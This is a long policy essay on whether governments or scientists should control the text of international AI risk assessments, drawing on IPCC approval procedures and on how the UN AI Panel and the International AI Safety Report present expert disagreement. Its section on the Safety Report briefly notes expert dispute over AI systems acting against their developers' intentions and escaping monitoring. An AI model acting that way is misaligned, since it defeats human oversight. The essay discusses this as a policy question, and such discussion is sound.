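People who want governments to approve the text of the AI assessments usually point to the IPCC. They argue that a government can't easily disown a sentence it has agreed to, and that delegates learn the science by arguing over it. They also argue that approval gives poorer countries a say that they don't get just by having a few of their nationals on an expert panel.

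### How governments approve a climate report

Governments influence an IPCC report long before they approve its wording. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, a scoping meeting of experts and officials first drafts an outline. The member governments then decide whether to produce the report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The outline contains only chapter titles and short bullet points, so the authors keep a lot of freedom, but governments already argue over its terms. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that some have opposed references to "fossil fuel" at this stage.

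Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors. Each working group's bureau, which governments elect, makes the final choice. Each writing team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

IPCC authors write the first draft without government involvement, and outside experts review it, usually for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review the second draft together for at least another eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments. The IPCC (2024) fact sheet on review says that the authors answer every comment on both drafts in writing and that the IPCC later publishes the answers. The Safety Report's rules never required this. Governments also comment in writing on the final draft of the summary, so the authors know before the meeting which sentences governments will dispute.

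The approval session usually lasts a week. Delegates go through the summary line by line while the authors assess each requested change and suggest wording. If a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, they may join the authors for an informal "huddle" at the back of the room. If many are unhappy, the chair can set up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If no compromise is possible, governments can record the disagreement or agree to delete the sentence.

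IPCC authors' power to refuse a change depends largely on custom and on the threat of a public dispute. Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?* states that they can veto any text they consider inaccurate, but the written procedures say only that the coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the full report. According to De Pryck's account, governments can't override the authors without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism, but they put strong pressure on them to compromise. During the approval of a 2014 report, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. A new AI body would have no such custom, so it would need to put the veto in its rules.

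### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments approve only a small part of what the IPCC publishes. A fact sheet from the IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of endorsement.

| Term | What it applies to | What governments do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Summaries for policymakers | Agree on every line, in consultation with the authors |
| Adoption | The longer part of a synthesis report, which combines the findings of other IPCC reports | Agree section by section, about a page at a time |
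| Acceptance | Full reports, including all the chapters | Agree that the report is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line |

The cover of a full report must describe it as accepted "but not approved in detail", and the lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. After acceptance, they may make only minor edits and changes that keep the chapters consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes. The summary must itself be consistent with the facts in the chapters, which guards against a negotiated summary altering the underlying science.

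Approval also doesn't require complete agreement. Under the rule Skea (2025) describes in *Aspiring to consensus*, governments that can't reach consensus must explain their differing views and can have them recorded. Scientific differences go into the report, and differences over policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. For example, a footnote in a 2007 summary records Austria's disagreement with a sentence about the future share of nuclear power.

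The biodiversity panel, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), follows the same model. Its plenary of governments approves the summary line by line but accepts the chapters without line-by-line approval. Between eight and two weeks before the plenary, governments can send written comments, which help the experts prepare but don't lead to a new draft.

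### Whether approval binds governments

In 2009, Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit that governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck reports a general expectation that nobody can question an approved statement in other international forums, especially the UN climate negotiations. If a negotiator disputes one, others can point out that the negotiator's own government agreed to it. Partly because governments approved the IPCC's summaries, campaigners have also used them as evidence in climate lawsuits.

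Events in 2018 show the limits of this argument. After governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings, only that the summary was consistent with the full report. Saudi Arabia recorded its "substantial disagreement" with references to countries' national climate pledges. At the climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report, and the conference welcomed its "timely completion" instead. Governments can therefore agree to every sentence and still distance themselves from the findings. Approval makes it awkward for them to claim that a summary misrepresents the science, which is useful but much less than full ownership.

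Governments can also use an approved text to resist action. The United Arab Emirates, which presided over the 2023 climate talks, claimed there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels to keep warming below 1.5°C. According to *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, it could make this claim partly by relying on the latest IPCC report.

The UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook* offers supporters of approval some evidence, though weak, that a report loses standing without an agreed summary. The report had come with a negotiated summary since 1997. In October 2025, governments spent five days on the summary of the seventh edition and could not agree, with Saudi Arabia and the United States among the objectors, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The report was published without an agreed summary. In December, delegates to the UN Environment Assembly could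 not agree how to mention it in a decision on the programme's strategy and left it out, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). A separate ministerial declaration did welcome its launch. The evidence is weak because the same political divisions could have caused both failures to agree.

### What delegates learn, and who gets heard

De Pryck, who observed IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, found that most government comments made the summaries clearer, and that some gave the authors a needed "reality check" on abstract statements. Delegates also have to understand a finding well enough to argue about it. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) consider this process valuable in itself, because the people involved also work on national policy and in other negotiations.

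This is plausible, but neither source measures what delegates learn. The Pacific water managers learned to read El Niño forecasts without approving any text, and government delegates could learn a good deal by helping set an assessment's questions and reviewing its drafts. Approval may give delegates an added incentive to pay attention, since their government may later be associated with a sentence they missed.

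One argument for government approval is that it lets poorer countries speak for themselves. Members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity, so an expert from Kenya is not there to present Kenya's concerns, and with 40 seats, most countries have no national on it. In an IPCC plenary, every government present can object. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of roughly 10,000 people, used this right in 2007 to obtain a footnote that was a useful scientific correction as well as a political one. The footnote questioned a reference to the "low costs" of using forests to limit climate change. Tuvalu pointed out that one of the report's own chapters said the costs rise significantly once other possible uses of the land are taken into account.

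An equal right to object doesn't give countries equal influence. A small group of countries generally dominates the discussions, and delegations of one or two people can't attend all the contact groups, which multiply towards the end of the week. *Politics of Approval* reports that governments often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. This favors countries that can send several specialists. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), written to help design a panel on antimicrobial resistance, treats participation by low- and middle-income countries as one of two key areas for learning from the IPCC. An AI body that adopted government approval would need to pay for delegates from poorer countries and give them the text early.

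### Government approval for AI assessments

Pouget and colleagues made one of the fullest cases for an IPCC-style process on AI in August 2024, before the UN had decided what kind of panel to create. They proposed that the UN produce broad reports over several years, with governments deeply involved, while independent scientists separately wrote a faster annual report on the most advanced systems. They warned that a purely scientist-led UN report could dilute the discussion of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. They also acknowledged that the IPCC model might be too ambitious, since similar bodies had not gained the same influence. The General Assembly chose a UN panel in which scientists control the text, which is close to what they had warned against.

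The essay *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* goes further, arguing that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". This is doubtful as a general rule, because the ozone assessments influenced governments without needing their approval. But it is a fair warning about assessments that governments neither asked for nor helped to plan.

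Developing countries asked for less than these writers recommended. In the negotiations, they sought a loose link to the UN Panel that covered only its administration and governance, and Oweke does not report any demand to approve the text. When the Group of 77 welcomed the Panel's members in February 2026, it asked for broad representation, respect for national sovereignty, and findings that would inform the Global Dialogue, but not for approval of the text. So the countries that approval is supposed to help have mainly sought influence over who writes the reports and how the body works.

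Review and approval also take a long time. The IPCC's normal minimum periods are six weeks for expert review and eight for each of the two government reviews. A week-long approval session brings the total to 23 weeks. An annual AI report on this schedule would have about seven months left for agreeing an outline, choosing authors, writing and revising. This is possible in principle, but governments can also cause delays at the start. By May 2025, according to Skea, three IPCC plenaries had failed to agree on a schedule for the next set of main reports.

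### What a two-thirds vote would do

In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published a proposal meant to keep government approval while avoiding such delays. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests a council of 40 governments, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write the annual report. Any government on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. The council would also approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

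In a body of 30 governments, about the number with nominees on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, changing a sentence would take 20 votes and blocking the change would take 11. In the proposed council of 40, it would take 27 and 14. The experts' text would stay as written unless a large majority voted to change it, so one determined government could not remove or weaken a sentence by itself, which is sometimes possible when everyone has to agree.

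In the vote on the whole report, however, 11 of the 30 governments could block approval, even if they had failed to change a single sentence. They could threaten to do so unless others accepted their amendments. The proposal doesn't specify what would happen to a report that failed this vote. A safer rule would let the experts publish it anyway, marked as lacking government approval.

Which countries benefit depends mostly on who has seats. The developing countries' bloc has 134 of the UN's 193 members, or 69%. If seats matched UN membership, the bloc would have about 21 of 30, or 28 of 40. Voting together, its members could change any sentence without support from richer countries. But they have very different interests in AI and would often disagree. Morse and colleagues would also reserve three or four seats for each region and encourage the election of leading AI countries. Pouget and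 colleagues describe the group that advised on the first Safety Report as largely high-income. In a group like that, richer countries might have the 20 votes needed to change a sentence, and poorer ones might lack the 11 needed to block it.

Under either distribution of seats, the United States and China would each have one vote, and neither could block the text alone, as any government can under a consensus rule. This makes deadlock less likely but weakens the argument that approving the text gives governments ownership of the report. In the council of 40, a report could pass with up to 13 governments voting against it, and more than 150 UN members would have no vote. None of these governments would have agreed to the text, and a government outvoted on an important finding could disown the report more easily than one that had accepted a compromise.

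The proposal also protects the science less well than the IPCC does in one respect. Two-thirds of the council could overrule the experts on the annual report, and nothing would require the new wording to match the evidence. The council could not overrule them on the more detailed reports from the panel's working groups, so the experts could be given the right to reject any amendment that contradicts those reports, much as IPCC authors defend their chapters.

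## The case for leaving the text to scientists

A right to reject unsupported amendments would protect the experts' findings, but the experts would still have to negotiate the wording with governments. Supporters of author control think governments should be able to commission an assessment, suggest questions and comment on drafts, but not vote on the wording.

### What a veto would do to an AI report

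Under a consensus rule, a sentence stays in the text only if every government accepts it. Authors who know this may write more cautiously before the meeting, and the record of the session would not show it. Pouget and colleagues think political interests are most likely to dilute findings where the science is most uncertain, such as in judgements about how likely different futures are. AI assessments depend heavily on such judgements. Nobody can show from existing data whether AI agents will keep improving at their current rate, so a delegate who dislikes a warning about them can call it speculative without disputing any facts.

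Scientists can also dilute a report by themselves. Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that consensus among 40 experts "has a cost", because they work toward a middle position. She called their report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Taking governments out of the drafting therefore removes only one source of caution, though an important one, because a government with a veto can hold out for weaker wording. A member of the UN Panel who wants weaker wording can't block the report and has to persuade colleagues who know the evidence.

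Leaving the text to scientists would save little time. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and the biodiversity panel's at three, but approval takes up little of that. Under the IPCC's minimum periods, review and approval together last 23 weeks. According to the UN Panel's July report, as summarized in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months, so they would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 over those 23 weeks. But most of that period goes to written reviews, which a careful scientist-led report also needs, and the approval meeting adds only one week.

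The more serious danger is that the meeting fails, as it did for the *Global Environment Outlook* in 2025, or that an urgent finding has to wait for the next meeting. The UN Panel published its September brief within months of the incident it assessed, and 193 governments would have struggled to approve it that quickly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) gives a council of governments a role in the annual report, but even it would let expert working groups release preliminary reports on urgent topics by themselves.

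*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, takes the point about speed further. It argues that international bodies built on representation and consensus, including the UN Panel, are ill-suited to any fast-changing technology. The September brief counts against that view, though a short brief on one incident is much easier to agree on than an annual report.

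Supporters of author control also object that governments would be editing findings about themselves. A finding that AI is too concentrated, or that leading companies have weak safeguards, is partly a finding about the United States and China. The reason for keeping companies away from the text is that they have a stake in the findings, and governments that fund, buy or promote the companies' systems have a stake too.

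The IPCC accepts a similar conflict of interest, since oil exporters help approve its summaries. The conflict is more concentrated in AI, where two governments, each with a veto, could keep unwelcome sentences about most of the industry out of a summary.

### Who wants scientists to control the text

According to Oweke, the countries of the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence" over the UN Panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that they made the point again at the appointment vote in February 2026, when the European Union stressed scientific excellence, independence and integrity. The United Kingdom listed trust in the Panel's independence among the "essential ingredients for the Panel's legitimacy" and for wide use of its reports. The United Kingdom therefore expected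 independence to make the Panel more legitimate as well as more credible, while developing countries had sought legitimacy through a link to governments.

At the June briefing, according to UN Transcripts, France called complete independence an "absolute prerequisite" and said it had tried to secure this when governments were defining the Panel's task. By then, support for independence extended well beyond rich countries. India wanted the Panel to avoid "becoming a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription". China endorsed the Panel's independence and objectivity, and Pakistan welcomed its being designed to be independent of governments as well as companies.

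Governments that praise independence can mean different things by it. Uganda worried about national and commercial monopolies. India also asked for "strict adherence" to the agreed mandate and equal attention to AI's benefits. Russia expected a "politically neutral" text that covered only non-military uses. These requests are reasonable, but a government that dislikes a finding could later cite any of them.

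The British officials who designed the Safety Report put its authors in control by giving the Chair the final decision. Pouget and colleagues point out that Britain set these procedures alone, so one government decided how independent the scientists would be. Bengio has since described the UN Panel as independent of companies, governments and "even the UN itself".

### The Carnegie proposal for two tracks

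Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after it held a workshop with the Oxford initiative. They thought no single institution could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted at once, so they favored author control for one kind of report and government involvement for another.

Governments would help draft the UN's broad, slower reports, while independent academics would run a faster track on advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions for the faster track but would have little further say. The academics could then weigh unpublished or unreviewed evidence by scientific standards. They could also write about forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be tempted to politicize.

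The independent report needed a permanent host, and the paper compared three candidates on competence, independence, resistance to political disputes, and global inclusiveness. A network of national AI safety institutes would have technical knowledge, but it had few members, most of them wealthy and politically friendly to one another. The OECD had long experience with yearly expert reports but was unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a nongovernmental federation of scientific bodies, did best on independence and inclusiveness but often depended on funding for single projects. The paper advised against the UN as host, partly because no UN staff knew as much about advanced AI as Britain's institute did. But it described a UN-led scientific report as the most viable option if only one process were possible.

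The two tracks would connect through a memorandum in which the UN formally requested the independent report as an input. They could also share advisers, send observers to each other's meetings and hold joint events. The paper warned against tying them too closely. If the independent report had to wait for a UN decision, a political dispute could delay it, and pressure to make the two sets of findings match could compromise its authors.

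| | Proposed UN report | UN Panel | Proposed independent report | Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Many AI risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Risks of advanced AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Who controls the text | Scientists and governments together | The 40 members | Independent academics | The Chair and writers |
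| What governments do | Help to scope, draft and approve | Set the mandate, appoint members, attend briefings | Perhaps endorse the questions | Comment through nominees |
| Timing | A cycle of several years | Yearly, plus briefs | At least yearly | About yearly, plus updates |
| Home | The UN | The UN | A permanent international host | A secretariat staffed by Britain's institute and Mila |

The Safety Report is fairly close to the proposed independent report, although it still lacks the permanent international host. The UN Panel is very different from the proposed UN report and closer to the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, whose scientists report to the General Assembly without needing governments to approve the text. Pouget and colleagues thought that model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee avoids safety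 standards and the economic benefits of the technology. Governments also review the radiation committee's drafts, while the UN Panel's account of its first report doesn't mention a government review.

The General Assembly assigned political discussion to the Global Dialogue instead of the report. This is a sensible alternative to joint drafting if governments use the Dialogue that way.

The leadership of the two existing assessments is also more closely linked than the paper envisaged, since Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had "relied upon" the Safety Report's synthesis of impacts and risks. Pouget and colleagues had cautioned the UN against relying too heavily on the independent report, because countries that felt excluded from it might reject the UN's work too.

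### How governments received a text they had not approved

Scientists who keep governments out of the drafting may lose governments' attention. Oweke warns that complete isolation can make findings irrelevant to policymakers. The reception of the UN Panel's first report is an early test of this risk.

At the June briefing, 35 delegations spoke, not including the United States, and none asked to approve or amend the report. Many wanted the Panel to do more than describe evidence. The Group of 77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped that its recommendations would be practical. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, because it would quickly become politicized.

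When the Global Dialogue opened on 6 July, delegates found a copy of the report on their chairs. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening session, shows that the Secretary-General first drew three warnings from the report, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of a shared truth, and then set out his own proposals.

Governments gave the report less attention. Only three of the first eleven government statements after the presentation mentioned it. Luxembourg's prime minister said it would help leaders make the right choices. Lesotho endorsed its point that the effects of AI depend on policy as well as technology. The Group of 77 said the report confirmed concerns that developing countries had raised all along, especially about the concentration of computing power and expertise. The other eight statements mostly described national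 strategies and general principles.

None of the eleven disputed a finding, whereas four countries had refused to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report even though governments had approved its summary. But those four were negotiating a decision whose wording mattered, while governments at the Dialogue only had to make speeches. Governments can easily praise or ignore a report that commits nobody to anything. Speakers also had three to five minutes each, and many had probably written their remarks before they read the report.

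Tanner and colleagues report that the American government sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative emphasized the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. At a closed meeting of AI policy experts later in July, some participants thought the report had widened the UN's discussion from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Dialogue abstract and were unsure about its future.

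Widening the discussion would be a real effect of the report, but the only evidence for it is the impression of a few unnamed participants. The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue is harder to interpret. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, the summary calls for moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop and govern it, a distinction the Panel had already made. But governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Dialogue, so they may have found support in the report for what they already wanted.

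Lack of approval probably explains only part of this muted response, since governments also had only five days to read the report and no decision to make. The May 2027 Dialogue will be a fairer test if governments receive the next report earlier.

### Independence without rules

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a Tech Policy Press commentary published two days after the Dialogue opened, also argues that the Panel's report doesn't explain how the Panel secures and demonstrates its independence from states or industry. Governments appoint the members, and the reports are timed for a meeting of governments. Without evidence of independence, the critics say, the Panel is hard to distinguish from the many interest groups in AI governance.

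Ressa had given the General Assembly a partial answer in June. She distinguished interest in the Panel's work, which she thought healthy, from interference. The Panel guards against interference through members' disclosures of interests, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. These measures may well work, but the confidentiality that keeps lobbyists out also stops everyone else from checking, so readers have to trust the members' word that nobody pressed them to change a finding.

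Diplomats and experts had identified the remedy before the Panel first met. At a meeting a week before the appointment vote, they called for peer review and for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making, according to the United Nations Foundation's summary, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Scientists can publish such rules without giving governments a vote, so the objection is strong against the UN Panel as it now works but weak against author control in general.

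### Comments without a veto

Letting governments comment on a full draft could answer much of the complaint about attention while leaving scientists in control of the text. Officials could correct errors about their own countries, and they would have to read the draft closely to find them. The Safety Report already invites such comments, and its 2024 interim version carried a brief dissent from the Irish nominee, who thought its tone "excessively negative". For the UN Panel, a comment round would also have met South Korea's request to see the text before the Dialogue.

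Giving governments a draft invites lobbying. The best protection is to publish every comment with the authors' reply, as the IPCC does. This would be a lot of work for 40 unpaid members and a small drafting staff. Participants in the United Nations Foundation's meeting recommended a small, empowered core writing team and clear processes for handling comments. Limiting the length of each government's submission would also help.

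Regular briefings are easier to arrange, but the June briefing shows that they can do little alone. It lasted almost three hours, and the co-chairs spent about half an hour of that answering 35 delegations. The chair cut off two speakers, and many questions went unanswered at the briefing. Delegations could send further questions in writing, and publishing the answers would help governments that were not there.

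The ozone assessments are one precedent for a report having influence without governments' approval. Pouget and colleagues cite another, the Stern Review of 2006, a British study of the economics of climate change that the UN drew on although it had no formal part in the UN's process. Still, a government that has only commented on a report hasn't agreed to it, so its negotiators can dispute a finding more freely.

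## The case for publishing disagreement

Supporters of government approval and supporters of author control disagree about who should have the last word on an assessment, but a third group of researchers thinks it matters more whether readers can see where experts disagree. Recording who objected and why can keep a report honest even when governments helped to word it. Scientists who write alone can still mislead governments if they present a split as agreement.

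Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, applied this idea to the IPCC. They gave the IPCC's early consensus reports much credit for the first climate treaties. But they argued that once scientists had established the general credibility of climate science, governments had more use for "a full exploration of uncertainty". Consensus reports focus on the expected outcome and often put a number on it. Policymakers then anchor on that number and overlook more extreme possibilities, on which experts agree less.

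AI assessments can establish agreed facts and report disputes as well. One could argue that the agreed facts should come first, because AI research is much less settled than climate science was in 2007. But the less settled a field is, the more an assessment leaves out if it covers only what all its members accept.

*Scientific Consensus-seeking*, by Hulme, describes a more general argument that Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, made in *Keep it complex* (2010). Stirling thinks that keeping several expert views open serves democratic decisions better than seeking a single consensus. Experts often disagree for good reasons. Hulme cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from identical data. If an assessment's authority depends on unanimity, the experts involved may announce agreement before they have reached it.

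David Guston, whose conditions for boundary organizations appear earlier, proposed that scientific assessments hold votes. Guston wrote, in a passage Hulme quotes, that a body that hides its disagreements "beneath a cloak of consensus" is not fully democratic. Courts and parliaments decide by majority, and people still accept their authority. The comparison is limited, because a court can enforce a split decision, while an assessment has to persuade its readers.

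### Forty experts and one number

A median or mean can hide disagreement among experts. Suppose 40 experts estimate the chance that AI causes a certain kind of disaster within ten years. Thirty say 2% and ten say 30%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%. The mean is (30 × 2% + 10 × 30%) ÷ 40, which is 9%. None of the experts gave 9% as their estimate, and the median would still be 2% if the ten who said 30% had said 90%.

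The choice between these averages could decide a policy. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and a $5 billion precaution would certainly prevent it. At 2%, the expected loss is $2 billion, so a government that goes by expected cost would not pay for the precaution. At 9%, the expected loss is $9 billion, so the government would pay for it. If an author publishes only one of the two figures, readers can't see that the decision depends on which average the author chose.

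A government that can see the split can ask what causes it. Perhaps the ten assume that companies will let AI agents run power grids, and the thirty assume they won't. Officials could then find out what the companies plan, or restrict the practice. If the two groups agree about the companies' plans but interpret the same laboratory results differently, funding better experiments would make more sense.

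### West Antarctica in the 2007 climate report

The main evidence that a consensus can understate a risk is the IPCC's treatment of sea level. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reproduces the details from Oppenheimer's article. The IPCC's 2007 summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100. This range covered mainly the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions, and the gradual response of ice sheets. It left out rapid changes in the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, which the models could not represent. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 meters.

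The IPCC's 2007 summary left out the previous report's estimate of how much West Antarctica might add to sea level after 2100. It acknowledged that ice sheets could push the rise above the projected range, but the top of that range was lower than in the previous report. A reader who looked only at the numbers could have concluded that the danger had shrunk, at a time when new observations were giving scientists more reason to worry.

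O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to study how scientists' consensus about West Antarctica fell apart between one IPCC report and the next. The IPCC authors decided not to give a prediction in the later report, so governments got less information about the danger when experts stopped agreeing. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that the IPCC could instead have surveyed experts and published the spread of their answers.

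*A closer look at the IPCC report*, a 2008 letter to *Science*, accused Oppenheimer and his co-authors of "several misleading statements" and disputed their suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The models were inadequate, and careful scientists might have left the ice sheets out of the range even if nobody had wanted agreement. The case shows that a consensus range can omit a serious possibility, but it is weaker evidence that the search for consensus caused the omission.

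Other researchers think scientists are cautious even without a formal procedure. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, suspected that a "John Mercer effect" made scientists cautious. He named it after a researcher who warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could make the West Antarctic ice sheet collapse. He noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that cautious scientists did better at getting research money. This is one person's impression. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underpredicted some important changes. They attributed this tendency, which they called "erring on the side of least drama", to scientific norms such as restraint and skepticism.

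The evidence for a general bias is suggestive, but it comes from one field, and climate assessments have also erred in the other direction. In another part of the 2007 report, the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Some critics of AI assessments also think the authors were too alarmed rather than too cautious.

By 2021 the IPCC had found a better way to report on the ice sheets. It gave a main range for sea-level rise, and added separately that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 if emissions were very high. It labeled the higher figure "low confidence". Governments could then see both what most of the evidence supported and what worried some experts.

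### What the UN Panel did with its disagreements

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". On the same page of its July 2026 report, the members "affirm their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). They acknowledge some disagreement, but don't say which findings were in dispute or how many members had doubts.

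Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel has smoothed over differences it was set up to reveal. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. They expect the Panel's 40 members, who come from many disciplines and regions, to disagree, and think much of an independent panel's value comes from showing which questions are contested. They ask the Panel to explain how it handles minority positions, what level of agreement counts as consensus, and how strong the evidence is for each competing view. They also want it to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and fuller declarations of interests.

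One detail of Tucker and colleagues' criticism is unfair. They quote the report as saying that "no member endorses every point", but the actual wording is that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". That is a standard disclaimer, and it doesn't show how much any member objected to.

The main criticism fits some parts of the report much better than others. The economics section reports disagreement well. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of about ten, depending on assumptions about adoption and about which tasks AI can take over. The Panel reports both a study that found falling employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters,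 who disagreed mostly about how the economy would respond to a given rate of AI progress and much less about how fast AI would progress. This finding is useful to a finance ministry because it indicates which question needs more research.

On loss of control, by contrast, the Panel doesn't mention that some experts consider the severe scenarios implausible. It states that the risk grows significantly as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. Loss of control is also missing from the Panel's list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, which includes jobs, productivity and the use of AI to make biological weapons. The members may all have agreed on this point, but if so, they could have said that and still described the dispute among other researchers.

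Agreement within the Panel would be worth knowing about. The philosopher Boaz Miller, whose work Hulme summarizes, argues that a consensus is a sign of knowledge if the people who agree share standards of evidence, have several lines of evidence for the same conclusion, and come from varied social backgrounds. The Panel does well on varied backgrounds because its members come from so many countries. Shared standards are harder to achieve among computer scientists, economists and experts on children's rights, so the Panel would need to explain how its members weighed different kinds of evidence.

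No member refused to sign off on the final report, but this shows little about how far they agreed, because the sign-off covered the report as a whole. A member who doubted three sentences out of several hundred would have been unlikely to reject the whole report, especially with the Global Dialogue a few weeks away. In the invented example, all ten worried experts might have signed a report that put the risk at 2%. The Panel could fix this by also letting members record disagreement with individual findings.

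### How the Safety Report words disputes

The 2026 Safety Report says much more about the dispute over loss of control. It states that expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think they are not, because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The report summarizes both sides fairly and provides references for each.

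They then explain that the two sides disagree because they have different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. The rest of the section reviews the evidence on each point, so a reader who doubts that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions can go straight to the research on that question.

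The section on jobs follows the same pattern. Some economists predict modest effects, while others expect much lower wages and employment if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues say these forecasts differ partly because economists disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

This wording gives no numbers. "Some experts" could mean two people or half the field. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the opposite view, but the number of references doesn't measure how many researchers hold each position. Two policymakers could read the same paragraph and form very different ideas of how worried researchers are.

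The UK government's rule about explaining disagreement in the Safety Report covers disputes in "the wider expert community", not those among the report's writers. If a third of the writers thought a paragraph was too reassuring, the report could leave out their objection and still follow the rule.

### The one formal dissent

The interim Safety Report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appears to contain the only formal dissent that either body has published. Its page headed "Differing views" has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel.

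In his entry on the report's negative tone, Seoighe recognized that the authors had described the future of AI as open. But he thought their language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the other entry, he asked later editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and the regulations that might reduce the risks. He considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

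Both entries concern tone and coverage, which affect whether governments find a report useful and fair, but neither disputes a scientific finding. Seoighe may have been speaking for others as well as himself, since he said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that he had worked as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts. The page adds only a few lines near the end of the report, and readers can judge the objections for themselves.

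Only one of the 75 contributors formally dissented, but the contributors wrote in the executive summary that "we continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Under the UK government's rules, only members of the Expert Advisory Panel could record a differing view, even one about tone. The writers and senior advisers included some of the people best qualified to dispute a technical finding, but they had no formal way to record an objection, even if they thought a probability was badly wrong.

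It is unclear whether contributors still have the right to have dissenting views noted. The UK government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, says they do, but the 2026 edition's table of contents has no "Differing views" section. Perhaps nobody asked for one, but a sentence confirming that members had the opportunity would have been useful to readers.

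### Ways to show a split

Assessment authors have several tools for reporting disagreement. The table applies them to the 40 invented experts.

| Tool | What the report might print | What readers still would not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence scale | "About 2% (medium confidence)" | That a quarter of the experts gave a figure 15 times higher |
| Range | "Between 2% and 30%" | How many experts are at each end |
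| Footnote | "About 2%", with a note that one expert thinks this too low | Whether anyone else agrees with the note |
| Signed minority statement | "About 2%", with a page of reasons from ten named experts | Whether others agreed but did not want to sign |
| Structured survey | "30 experts said 2%, and 10 said 30%" | Why they differ, unless the survey asked |

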